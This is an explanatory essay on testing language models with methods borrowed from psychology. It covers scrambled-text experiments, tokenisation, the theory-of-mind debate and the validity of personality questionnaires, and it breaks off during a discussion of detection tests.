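# Evaluating language models with methods from psychology: task completion versus perception and comprehension of corrupted text

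## Language models, psychological experiments and scrambled text

A language model is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to continue text. This lets it answer questions, solve arithmetic problems, translate and summarise. It is fairly easy to measure how well a model does these things, but harder to establish what explains a good score. Some researchers have therefore turned to psychology, which has long had to draw conclusions about minds from outward behaviour. They give models experiments originally designed for people, or adapted versions of them.

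Scrambled text is one method borrowed from psychology. Skilled readers can often make sense of a sentence whose words have jumbled letters, and psychologists have used that ability to study how reading works. Researchers can give a language model the same sentence and check whether it carries out the task the sentence sets, and whether it perceives, restores and understands the sentence itself. A model may succeed at the task with or without understanding the text, and may understand the text but fail at the task, so the meaning of a test score depends on which of the two the test measures.

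### From text to tokens, and from tokens to an answer

A language model usually receives text as tokens, units that are often whole words or parts of words, rather than as letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of numbered entries. The model uses each token's number to look up a vector, a long list of numerical values, and the rest of the network works on the resulting sequence of vectors. Developers derive the vocabulary from a body of text, mostly by frequency. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from small symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare strings are split into several.

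A language model produces its output one token at a time. The network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary based on the sequence so far, and the program picks one and appends it. This repeats until the answer is complete. A model can answer immediately, with a "yes" or a number, or write out intermediate steps first. Those steps become part of the text the model is continuing, so the final answer can draw on them. Experimenters can ask for such steps in the prompt, which is called chain-of-thought prompting, and developers now train many models to write them unprompted.

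A model that reasons in writing can write out a repaired version of a scrambled sentence before starting the task. If it must answer immediately, any repair has to happen inside the network and does not appear in the output.

A token's number doesn't show how the token is spelled, so the model has to learn spelling indirectly from its training text. Language models have famously miscounted the Rs in "strawberry", and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that people widely attribute this failure to tokenisation. Capital letters, a leading space or neighbouring punctuation can change how a tokenizer splits the word. The paper counts 22 distinct tokens across a handful of variants of "strawberry" in the tokenizer of GPT-4. It argues that models can learn the spelling of tokens from enough data, but that having to do so makes their learning less efficient.

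Scrambling a familiar word changes its tokens, often completely. The tokenizer of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, has a single token for "doctor", but it splits "doctro", with the last two letters swapped, into "doct" and "ro". The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.2 also has one token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "do", "ct" and "ro". A person sees the same six letters with two swapped, while the model receives a sequence of numbers that has nothing in common with the earlier one.

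Inserted letters have a similar effect, and the resulting fragments can have their own meanings. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, while "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg". Sperduti and Moreo (2025) argue in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* that when "person" is a single token, the model treats "peorsn" as something entirely distinct and cannot use the shared letters as a human reader would.

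It is therefore surprising that many models can cope with scrambled words. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) call the result counter-intuitive and suggest, as one untested explanation, that training text contains many errors that a model can learn from.

Tokenisation is also unlikely to explain all of the difficulty. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen small models that differed only in their tokenizer. One used a tokenizer that cuts text into single bytes, so "doctor" and "doctro" reached the model as the same six letters in a different order. Despite this direct access to the letters, the model still lost 17 percent of its accuracy on English questions with typing errors, against an average of 15 percent for all fourteen. Across every kind of noise and all five languages, it did somewhat better than average, losing 18 percent against 22. The question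 sets were small, so gaps of a few points mean little.

### Benchmarks and psychological experiments

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a rule for scoring them. Studies of scrambled text often use GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths word problems, and BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Researchers run several models on the same items and rank the models by the share they answer correctly. The ranking helps people choose a model but gives little indication of why a model scored as it did, since a model that can do the arithmetic may tie with one that has memorised the answers.

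A psychological experiment instead aims to measure a construct, an ability or trait that researchers cannot observe directly, such as sensitivity to the order of letters. The experimenter compares behaviour between conditions that differ in one respect. Researchers learn about the construct from the difference in behaviour, and the overall level of performance may hardly matter.

Matt Davis of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge describes an experiment on scrambled words by the psychologists Manuel Perea and Stephen Lupker. Participants had to decide as fast as possible whether a string of letters, such as USHER, was a real word. Just before it, another string flashed up for 50 milliseconds, masked so that participants did not see it. They responded faster after "uhser", which swaps two inner letters, than after "ushre", which swaps the last two. The difference in speed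 is therefore evidence about how readers process inner and outer letters, which a single score on a reading test could not provide.

Researchers rule out other explanations for an effect by using a control condition, a version of the test that removes the supposed cause. The study with the "youneg" example used one to separate two effects of a typing error, which misspells the word and usually increases the number of tokens in the model's input. The researchers also gave the model the correctly spelled "young", split into two tokens, "y" and "oung". If the model handles "youneg" differently from this version, the extra token cannot be the reason.

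Experiments on models can also vary several things at once. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scrambled a target word to five degrees and, independently, left five different proportions of the surrounding words visible. They tested three Llama models under the resulting 25 conditions to find out whether the models relied on the form of the word or on its context, which a ranking of the models would not have shown.

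*Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) offers its scrambled datasets both as a benchmark for comparing models and as a psychological probe of how models process language. Using the same items for both purposes is legitimate, but readers have to notice which purpose a given score supports, because a high ranking is not in itself the result of a controlled comparison.

Yu and colleagues also appeal to two branches of psychology, one for each family of test. Behavioural psychology studies how people and animals observably behave, and how their responses depend on circumstances and on the consequences of earlier responses. In its strict form, it explains behaviour without referring to mental states. Cognitive psychology studies the inner processes, such as perception, memory and reasoning, that lead from a stimulus to a response. Researchers cannot observe these processes directly, so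 they infer them from evidence such as errors, response times and eye movements.

### Ways of corrupting a sentence

Corrupted text is text whose letters, words or sentences have been reordered, deleted, replaced or interrupted with extra characters. Kinds of corruption differ in what they destroy. The table applies five of them to the sentence "Birds sing softly in the trees."

| Kind of corruption | Result | What survives |
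|---|---|---|
| Inner letters shuffled | Bdris snig stolfy in the teres. | First and last letters, word order, very short words |
| All letters shuffled | dsiBr gnsi ltyosf ni eth esrte. | The set of letters in each word, word order |
| Letters reversed | sdriB gnis yltfos ni eht seert. | Everything, once the reader knows the rule |
| Word order shuffled | trees softly the Birds in sing. | The spelling of every word |
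| Characters inserted | Birkds siqng sofwtly ivn thxe trzees. | All the original letters, in their original order |

Words with their letters reversed look about as unreadable as words with their letters fully shuffled, but reversal follows a fixed rule, so anyone who spots it can undo it exactly. Shuffling the order of the words instead leaves most of the tokens recognisable but removes the grammar. A sentence about birds in trees loses little meaning this way, but shuffling "the dog bit the man" makes it unclear who bit whom.

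Researchers also delete letters and rearrange whole sentences within a passage, and they vary the amount of corruption. Cao and colleagues scrambled 20, 50 or 100 percent of the words in a text. Yu and colleagues raised the number of changes inside each word from one to four. "Scrambled text" can therefore be quite mild in one experiment and close to gibberish in another. Cao and colleagues deliberately left numerals intact, and numerals also survive in the letter-scrambled maths problems that Yu and colleagues print, so a word problem may still contain a clean "$20" among mangled words.

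In principle, shuffling letters can permanently destroy information. "Salt" and "slat" differ only in the order of their inner letters, as do "form" and "from", so a reader cannot tell them apart by spelling alone once those letters are shuffled. Sperduti and Moreo measured how common this is in the British National Corpus, a large sample of English. Of almost 1.1 million distinct word forms, only 1,372 become confusable with another when the order of the inner letters is ignored, and 13,904 when the order of all letters is ignored.

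Context resolves most of the remaining cases. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out such words in otherwise clean sentences and had BERT, an older language model from Google, choose between the candidates. It chose the right one about 97 percent of the time. A reader who makes full use of the letters and the context can therefore usually recover the original of a scrambled English sentence. A particular model may not be able to do so, and BERT had an easier task because the surrounding words were not scrambled.

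### The word "typoglycemia"

The popular name for reading words with jumbled inner letters is "typoglycemia", a blend of "typo" and "hypoglycemia". It comes from an internet meme rather than the scientific literature. In September 2003, a scrambled paragraph began to circulate online, claiming that, according to research at Cambridge University, the order of letters in a word does not matter as long as the first and last are in place. Davis, who worked on language in Cambridge, knew of no such research there. An update to his web page traces the original demonstration to Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham.

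The claim is also too strong. In *Raeding Wrods With Jubmled Lettres* (2006), Rayner, White and colleagues called the Cambridge story a hoax and found that jumbled words are generally harder to read. Davis points out that the famous paragraph is easier than it looks because many of its words are too short to change, and many of the altered ones only swap two neighbouring letters. The same rule applied to a news report turns "manslaughter" into "magltheuansr", which few people will read at a glance.

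Researchers who study language models nevertheless use the word, with varying care. Cao and colleagues describe it in a footnote as a meme without specific scientific backing, but use it for illustration. Yu and colleagues treat it as an established phenomenon of human reading and extend it to shuffled words and sentences. The narrower sense, in which each word's first and last letters stay fixed and the inner ones are out of order, is clearer and closer to the meme.

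### One problem, two requests

Here is a short arithmetic problem with its inner letters shuffled, condensed from a longer one in *Mind Scramble*:

> A box hdols fuor dzoen btoltes of wtear. Eevlen pylaers ecah tkae trhee btoltes. How mnay btoltes are lfet?

An experimenter can ask a model to solve the corrupted maths problem. The correct answer is 15, since four dozen is 48 and eleven players take 33. Yu and colleagues use an ordinary instruction to solve a maths problem, with space for the reasoning steps before the final number. This is a completion test, meaning that the model does the original task from corrupted text.

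The experimenter can also ask the model to write out the original. The correct response is then the three sentences in normal spelling, and the number 15 is irrelevant. Yu and colleagues make this request by telling the model to correct the scrambled letters in each word. This is one form of perception test, meaning a test with questions about the corrupted text itself. Cao and colleagues likewise used a single scrambled sentence, about the winner of a golf tournament, for two tasks. They had GPT-4 restore the sentence and answer a multiple-choice question from it.

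The two requests depend on different parts of the text. To reach 15, a model needs the quantities and the fact that the players take bottles away. It could mistake "wtear" for "wine" and still answer correctly, but the same mistake would make a restoration of the text wrong. A model that restored every word perfectly might still multiply eleven by three incorrectly.

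## The argument for testing models as psychologists test people

Solving the bottle problem and writing it out in normal spelling are both behaviour, and an experimenter can score either one. Whether the scores reveal anything about perception or understanding depends on a more general argument for studying language models the way psychologists study people. Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues make that argument in *Machine Psychology* (2023), which they revised in 2024 and whose title now serves as a name for this kind of research. It has four premises:

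1. Users of a model encounter its behaviour, and researchers can study that behaviour even when a company keeps the network itself secret.
2. Benchmark scores do not show how a model solves a task.
3. A controlled experiment can, because it ties a construct to a predicted difference in behaviour between conditions.
4. An experiment designed for people keeps its meaning when the subject is a model.

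The first three premises would justify careful experiments on models, whether or not the experiments came from psychology. Borrowing psychology's experiments and its names for the abilities they measure depends on the fourth premise, which critics attack most.

### Studying behaviour from the outside

An early example is *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3* (2023), in which Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz treated OpenAI's 2020 model as a participant in classic experiments on judgement and decision-making. In one, the Linda problem, participants read a description of an outspoken woman and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the combination, although two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. GPT-3 made the same mistake. In a game of repeated choices between options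 with unknown payoffs, it earned more than people did, but it did not seek out the less familiar options. It also did badly at causal reasoning, and small changes to the written puzzles caused it to make serious mistakes. Binz and Schulz found this without access to the model's weights, which OpenAI had not released.

The main alternative to this approach is interpretability research, which traces the components inside a network that produce an answer. Its advocates can object that any pattern of behaviour is compatible with several mechanisms. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, use multiplication as an example. A system might carry out the steps of multiplying or look up each answer in a stored table, and its outputs would be the same for every problem in the table.

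A behavioural experiment can distinguish calculating a sum from looking it up in a table by posing a sum that no plausible table would contain. Behavioural experiments also complement interpretability research, because researchers need a well-described behaviour before they know what to look for inside a network. Outsiders cannot inspect the networks of most leading commercial models, so behaviour is their only evidence.

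Results from closed models can be less reliable, however. Hu and colleagues warn that a company may update a model on the items it failed, which raises its score without changing how it works. They recommend openly available models, which stay fixed once downloaded.

### Benchmark scores and controlled comparisons

One defence of benchmarks is that they can be useful without explaining anything. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) severely criticise current testing in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, but they accept that benchmarks rank models well. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only among models with the same training data, so this defence does not cover comparisons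 between models and people. Because a reliable ranking is not an explanation, the defence also does not refute the second premise.

A controlled experiment can be informative even when its items have no correct answer, which a benchmark would need for scoring. For example, English speakers tend to guess the gender of an unfamiliar name from its sound. They are likely to continue "After Corlak went to bed" with "he", but "After Corla went to bed" with "she". Duan, Li and Cai (2024), in *MacBehaviour*, ran this experiment on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna and found the same tendency in all three. Because the names are invented and each pair differs only in its endings, the shift in pronouns is evidence that the models respond to the form of a name.

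However, controlled comparisons do not require psychology. Computational linguists have long built diagnostic datasets, whose items expose a particular shortcut. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues made one for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that the models only checked for shared words, so they included pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Models with good benchmark scores failed most of the pairs in which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

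Psychology offers human results for comparison, theories about what a difference between conditions means, and decades of experience with experiments that misled researchers. Researchers can compare a model's performance on clean and scrambled versions of a maths problem without any of this, but they need psychology to support the claim that a test of restoring scrambled text measures perception.

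### The dispute over theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and intend. The argument over whether language models have it illustrates why controls matter.

Psychologists often test children with stories about false beliefs. In February 2023, Michal Kosinski gave such stories to several language models. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, and she reads the label. Kosinski had GPT-3.5 complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 percent. When the sentence was about what Sam sees after opening the bag, the model gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 percent. In a second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and while he is away Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket.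 Kosinski concluded that the model performed about as well as nine-year-old children.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed false-belief stories so that the characters should no longer hold the false belief. GPT-3.5 still attributed it to them.

| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability GPT-3.5 gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
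| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
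| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is where he left it | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is where John left it | 99% |

Ullman argues that eight failures should outweigh a larger number of successes. If a machine solves a hundred simple multiplication problems but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should average the results and conclude that it has learned 99 percent of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it never learned the general method.

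Kosinski's final version, from 2024, used much stricter tests. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks by hand, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Each task included controls in which the character's belief is true, like Ullman's alterations, and versions that swapped the label and the contents. A model earned credit only if it got all eight stories in a task right. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds. The version of GPT-3.5 that had seemed comparable to nine-year-olds solved 20 percent. The tasks were also new, so the controls may not account for the whole drop, but the example shows how much an impressive score can depend on a lack of controls. Kosinski also answered Ullman directly. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the eight altered stories derive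 from only two tasks and that the model that failed them was the older GPT-3.5.

Ullman assumed that people would find the altered stories easy. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people. Hu and colleagues point out that people in these experiments also did worse on altered stories, though the models did even worse. Part of the models' failure may therefore come from the altered stories' added complexity.

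Strachan and colleagues also used a test about faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. Both GPT models did badly on it, and LLaMA2-70B did better than people. One of the questions is whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark hurtful, and in the standard stories the correct answer is always no. The researchers wrote new variants to find out whether the models were inferring this from the story. LLaMA2-70B tended to say that the speaker did not know even when the story implied otherwise, so its high score probably reflected a bias. The GPT models had declined to commit themselves, and they did much better when asked which possibility was more likely. This suggests that their low scores reflected reluctance to commit rather than an inability to infer what the speaker knew.

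Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, altered the transparent-bag story step by step to find where models fail. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. It is debatable whether this is a failure of theory of mind, because a model may not connect what people can see with what they believe, or it may have a poor grasp of transparency, which does not clearly concern other minds.

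Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from an unstated disagreement about what it means to "have" theory of mind. Most favourable studies test whether a model gives the same answers as people. Most critical ones test whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation, and a model could meet the first standard without meeting the second. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a comment on Kosinski's paper, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that he controlled for simple shortcuts but ask for tests of other explanations, such as learned associations. They want researchers to build a case from many kinds of evidence, as animal behaviour researchers do.

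More recent work has moved from stories to games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models and people play against a computer opponent. In one game, an employee repeatedly decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The opponent adapts to the player's expectations, so a player does well by anticipating its reactions. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, earned about as much as people did. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to opponents of three levels of sophistication and outperformed people. The researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z because models have a bias in the ordinary version.

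They also fitted three mathematical models of decision-making to the choices. In the first, a player learns only from its own payoffs. In the second, it tracks the opponent's habits, and in the third, it also predicts how its own moves will influence the opponent. The third model fitted the human choices best, and Sohail and colleagues report signs of such reasoning in language models too, to a degree that varies with developer and model size. This method infers computation from behaviour alone, but it can only find the best of the candidates the researchers included.

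Asking a model to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own raised the earnings of all three models they tested this way, but it is hard to tell why. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 14.2 to 22.4 points per round even though its predictions were worse than chance, and DeepSeek's model predicted no better than chance. Groups that switched between moves more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by changing how often the models switched.

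### Runs, prompts and participants

Sohail and colleagues count 2,099 language-model agents as participants, alongside 251 people. The agents are repeated runs of a few models. Runs can differ because the program usually picks each token with some randomness. Treating runs as a sample is harmless when the claim is about one model under one prompt, because more runs make the estimate more precise, as more tosses do for a coin.

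A statistical test can mislead when it seems to support a broader claim. Asking GPT-4.1 for a prediction improved its earnings in the inspection game by 6.3 standard deviations, when 0.8 conventionally counts as a large effect. But runs of a single model can vary much less than people do, which makes a difference look enormous on this scale. Researchers can also learn a good deal about GPT-4.1 from fifty runs of it, but very little about the next model.

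Whether a run resembles a person's visit to the laboratory also depends on how the trials are presented. Duan and colleagues distinguish two designs. A researcher can present all the trials in one conversation, where earlier questions and answers become part of the model's input, or start a new conversation for every trial. The first design resembles an ordinary experiment with one participant, while the second is more like testing a new person on every trial. Studies that do not report which design they used are hard to compare.

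Repeating a prompt also cannot make up for testing too few prompts. Ullman initially reported that GPT-3.5 also failed a second question about the transparent bag, on which food Sam loves eating. The cause turned out to be an accidental double space in the story. The model favoured popcorn (58 percent) with one space and chocolate (53 percent) with two. Repeating either version a thousand times would have given a more precise estimate for that version without showing that the spacing affected the answer.

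This sensitivity is an objection to the whole approach, because a difference between conditions might come from an irrelevant detail of the wording. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend using many varied versions of each item, so that the effects of particular wordings can average out and the researcher can see whether the predicted difference persists. Varied versions are easy to produce with scrambled text, since a program can scramble thousands of sentences in seconds. The researcher also needs to vary the instruction that accompanies the sentences.

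### Why a human test may lose its meaning

Kosinski argued that if a model passes theory of mind tests, either the model has theory of mind or the tests do not measure it, in which case psychologists should also stop relying on them for children. Ullman rejects this dilemma. People interpret a test result in light of what else they know about the test-taker. Children learn from far less language than models do, and there is reason to think they are built differently, so a correct answer can be good evidence of theory of mind in a child but poor evidence of it in a model.

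Hu and colleagues make the same point with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red mark on its forehead looks into a mirror. Touching the mark on its own head suggests that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

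Psychologists have a formal requirement for carrying a test over from one group to another, called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues explain it with a simple model of how someone answers a questionnaire item:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the answer, ξ ("xi") is the person's level of the hidden trait, and α is a baseline. The loading λ says how strongly the trait affects the answer, and ε is noise. A test is invariant for a group g if

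F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of answers. In words, once the level of the trait is fixed, group membership makes no further difference to the answers. If this fails, equal scores in the two groups need not mean equal levels of the trait. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) observes that psychologists examine this assumption thoroughly when they move a test between groups of people, whereas nobody can take it for granted between people and models.

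Sühr and colleagues examine one item from a standard personality inventory, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect open-mindedness and little else. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in answers (0.60 squared). When they gave GPT-4 the inventory a hundred times, the loading fell to 0.25, or about 6 percent of the variation, and the item's loading on neuroticism was nearly as large. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items from the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each one every time.

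Average scores can hide such differences. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's averages tend to lie near the middle. Many inventories include reverse-keyed statements, for which disagreement counts towards the trait. On these, a model that always gives the same answer will score high on some items and low on others, so its average will also fall near the middle.

### Phantom traits in questionnaires

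In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) asked whether two questionnaires measure the same hidden traits in models as in people. The first, the HEXACO-60, has 60 statements covering six dimensions of personality, including extraversion and honesty-humility. The second has 42 statements about darker traits such as sadism, psychopathy and entitlement. They compared answers from 365 people in Britain with 401 sets of answers from each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. To vary the models' answers, they drew a different temperature for each run, a setting that controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens.

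They used factor analysis to look for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. People who say they make the first move in social situations also tend to say they make friends in new places, and a single trait, extraversion, would explain both. If the models had the same traits as people, the same groups of items should appear in their answers.

The models' answers did not group the way people's did. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items in every run, which made the analysis impossible. On the dark traits, GPT-3.5 Turbo's and GPT-4's answers to different items had too little in common to form any factors. On the HEXACO-60, Peereboom and colleagues first tried to fit the six established dimensions. The fit for people was mediocre. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model fit produced correlations greater than 1, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. They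 then let the analysis find whatever groups it could. The human answers largely fell into the expected dimensions. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed statements, which suggests that the answers followed the direction of the wording more than its content. GPT-4 did have two small factors that made sense, one for honesty-humility and one for emotionality. Further runs at ten fixed temperatures also produced no sensible structure.

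The researchers also found that, judged by average scores alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have appeared more sadistic and more prone to entitled rage than people. But its scores on the dark traits correlated positively with its scores on honesty-humility, at about 0.4, whereas in people the correlations were between −0.33 and −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were weakly negative, as theory predicts, and might alone have led someone to declare the questionnaires valid for that model.

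The study covers only two questionnaires and three models, all from one company and now old. It also assumes that a model resembles a population and that each run resembles a member of it. Peereboom and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a model learns from text by countless people and samples from what it has learned. But a model might be more like one person who fills in the same form 401 times. Factor analysis would then reveal little, because it depends on stable differences between people. Peereboom and colleagues reply that the correlations between traits should still have pointed in the expected direction, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo's did not.

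This reply is not fully convincing, because a correlation across people need not hold within one person. Fast typists often make fewer errors than slow ones, but a given typist makes more errors when hurrying. The results show that researchers cannot use the questionnaires on these models in the usual way, but are weaker evidence that the models have no stable dispositions of any kind.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and compared the scores with how the models behaved in realistic tasks. Because the study compares different models, it does not matter whether runs of a model count as people. The scores did not match the behaviour, and in some cases the relation was negative. This is the more damaging result for anyone who wants to use a questionnaire to predict what a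 model will do.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded items slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. Models' answers then diverged noticeably from people's, even those of CENTAUR, a model trained specifically on people's responses in psychological experiments. Their concern is with researchers who use models as substitutes for human participants, but the result also bears on the fourth premise, because it shows that a model can agree with people on the original items and still differ from them on a close variant.

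Critics propose different remedies. Lea Löhn and colleagues, in *Is Machine Psychology Here?* (2024), proposed seven requirements for using human tests on models and found widespread shortcomings in 25 existing studies, including poor reproducibility and a lack of suitable ways to check validity. Sühr and colleagues would replace human tests with new ones, based on the dimensions along which models actually vary. Anxiety might be meaningless for a model, and some useful dimensions might have no human counterpart. They concede that this will be hard, since nobody has defined the population of language models or a representative sample of it, and the models change quickly. Researchers studying models have one great advantage over psychologists, because they can alter a model's training data or its input and observe directly what changes.

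### Tests with right and wrong answers

The evidence from questionnaires does not apply directly to scrambled text. Questionnaires collect self-descriptions, and the answers alone don't show whether they are true. The bottle problem and its restoration each have a correct answer, so researchers can check a model's responses without factor analysis. Hagendorff and colleagues also distinguish self-report from behavioural experiments, and the fourth premise is much easier to defend for behavioural experiments.

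Sühr and colleagues extend their criticism to tests of this kind, including school examinations and intelligence tests. A correct answer shows that the model solved the item, but inferring a general ability from it relies on regularities among people. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually be trusted not to invent court cases. Language models have passed it, but a judge in Wyoming has sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system generated. The exam's legal questions were valid, but passing did not predict the same things about a model as it does about a lawyer.

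Adapting an experiment for a model can also change what it measures. Young children often see false-belief stories acted out with dolls. Hu and colleagues note that in a written version every detail seems significant, because readers assume the writer had a reason to include it. For example, a sentence saying that Sam cannot smell what is in the transparent bag may suggest that she has to rely on the label. They advise researchers to identify the extra demands a test makes, design controls for them, and measure human performance instead of assuming that people succeed. Otherwise, researchers may mistake poor performance caused by the test conditions for a lack of competence, the underlying ability.

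Experiments with scrambled text don't require converting a scene into a description, since people and models both get a written sentence. They therefore still test whether the reader can recover the words. Psychologists mostly used them to measure how sensitive readers are to the position of letters, but they may not measure this in a model, because it receives tokens instead of letters.

### Psychological words for machine behaviour

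Hagendorff and colleagues defend the use of psychological vocabulary with the idea of "thick description", a phrase the anthropologist Clifford Geertz popularized. A thin description of a wink is that an eyelid closed, and a thick one is that somebody signalled to a friend. Similarly, a thin description of a model's error is that a network computed some probabilities, and a thick one is that the model fell for the Linda problem. The thin description is true of everything a model does, so it cannot explain why the model gets one puzzle right and another wrong. The thick description groups the error with similar ones and lets us predict what the model will do with a new puzzle of the same kind.

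Critics reply that such words carry unwanted assumptions. Ullman warns that people readily attribute minds to things that lack them, much as they see faces in clouds, and concludes that researchers should start with a strong presumption against mental abilities in models. Sühr and colleagues compare a language model's personality score to the reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They also see a legal danger, because a company may find it easier to shift blame for harm onto its chatbot if the public comes to regard the chatbot as having a personality of its own.

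The defence works only for words whose predictions somebody has tested. "Sadistic" fails for GPT-3.5 Turbo because the answers behind the label are not related to one another as they are in people. "Perceive" is easier to defend in scrambled-text research if it means that a model can detect the damage and restore the words, which anyone can check. It is misleading if it suggests that the model sees jumbled letters as a human reader does.

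## Completing a task, perceiving the text, restoring it and understanding it

Yu and colleagues divide the tests in *Mind Scramble* into completion tests and perception tests. Both kinds are worth running, but the researchers' reason for the division is weak, and "perception" covers several abilities, some of which a model can have without the others.

### How Yu and colleagues built their tests

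Yu and colleagues took their test items from five existing datasets: GSM8K for maths, MBPP for writing short programs, BoolQ and SQuAD for questions about a passage, and CSQA for multiple-choice questions about common sense. A program cut the text of each item into characters, words or sentences, then reordered, deleted or inserted some of them and rejoined the pieces. It could change everything or only the beginning, the inside or the end, and it could swap neighbouring pieces or reverse the whole order. These options gave more than twenty kinds of corruption. The researchers put the corrupted text into prompts for eight models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT families.

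The instruction in the prompt determines whether a test measures completion or perception. In a completion test, which Yu and colleagues call TypoC, the model must do the dataset's own task, such as solving a GSM8K problem or writing an MBPP program. In a perception test, or TypoP, it must restore the original text ("Rectify"), summarize it ("Summarize") or translate it ("Translate"). Researchers can use the same corrupted passages in both tests, so they can compare the results without one set of passages being harder.

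### The appeal to behavioural and cognitive psychology

Yu and colleagues link completion tests to behavioural psychology and perception tests to cognitive psychology. They describe the two together as a progression from shallow to deep analysis.

Cognitive psychologists, however, can also observe only behaviour. Perea and Lupker's participants did a task with correct answers, much like the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, and the task was informative about reading because it compared "uhser" with "ushre". By that standard, a maths problem could be part of a cognitive experiment if the researchers compared swaps of inner letters with swaps of final letters. They would learn much less about mental processes from a single score for restoring sentences, even though it comes from a perception test.

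Summarising and translating are also tasks that people use language models for every day. If Yu and colleagues had started from a translation dataset, translating its corrupted sentences would have been a completion test by their own definition.

Their account of the completion tests makes the distinction even less clear. They write that these tests reflect a model's ability to comprehend scrambled prompts, and that success at either kind of test requires grasping both the scrambled details and the wider context. But a model can solve the bottle problem even if it misreads "wtear", so completing a task doesn't always require grasping the scrambled details. If it did, the perception tests would add little.

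A better reason to run both kinds of test, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that they make different demands on a model. Researchers who have both results can therefore rule out some explanations that either result alone would leave open.

### Detection, identification, restoration and comprehension

Reading corrupted text involves at least four abilities. Detection is noticing that something is wrong with the text. Identification is working out which parts are damaged. Restoration is writing out the original text. Comprehension is being able to use the text's meaning, whether or not the reader can reproduce the exact wording.

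A test of detection has to include clean texts as well as corrupted ones, because otherwise a model that always reports damage would get a perfect score. The prompt also has to avoid revealing whether a text is corrupted. The Rectify prompt and the prompt that Cao and colleagues used for recovering sentences both tell the model that the letters are scrambled, so neither test can show whether a model would have noticed the damage by itself.

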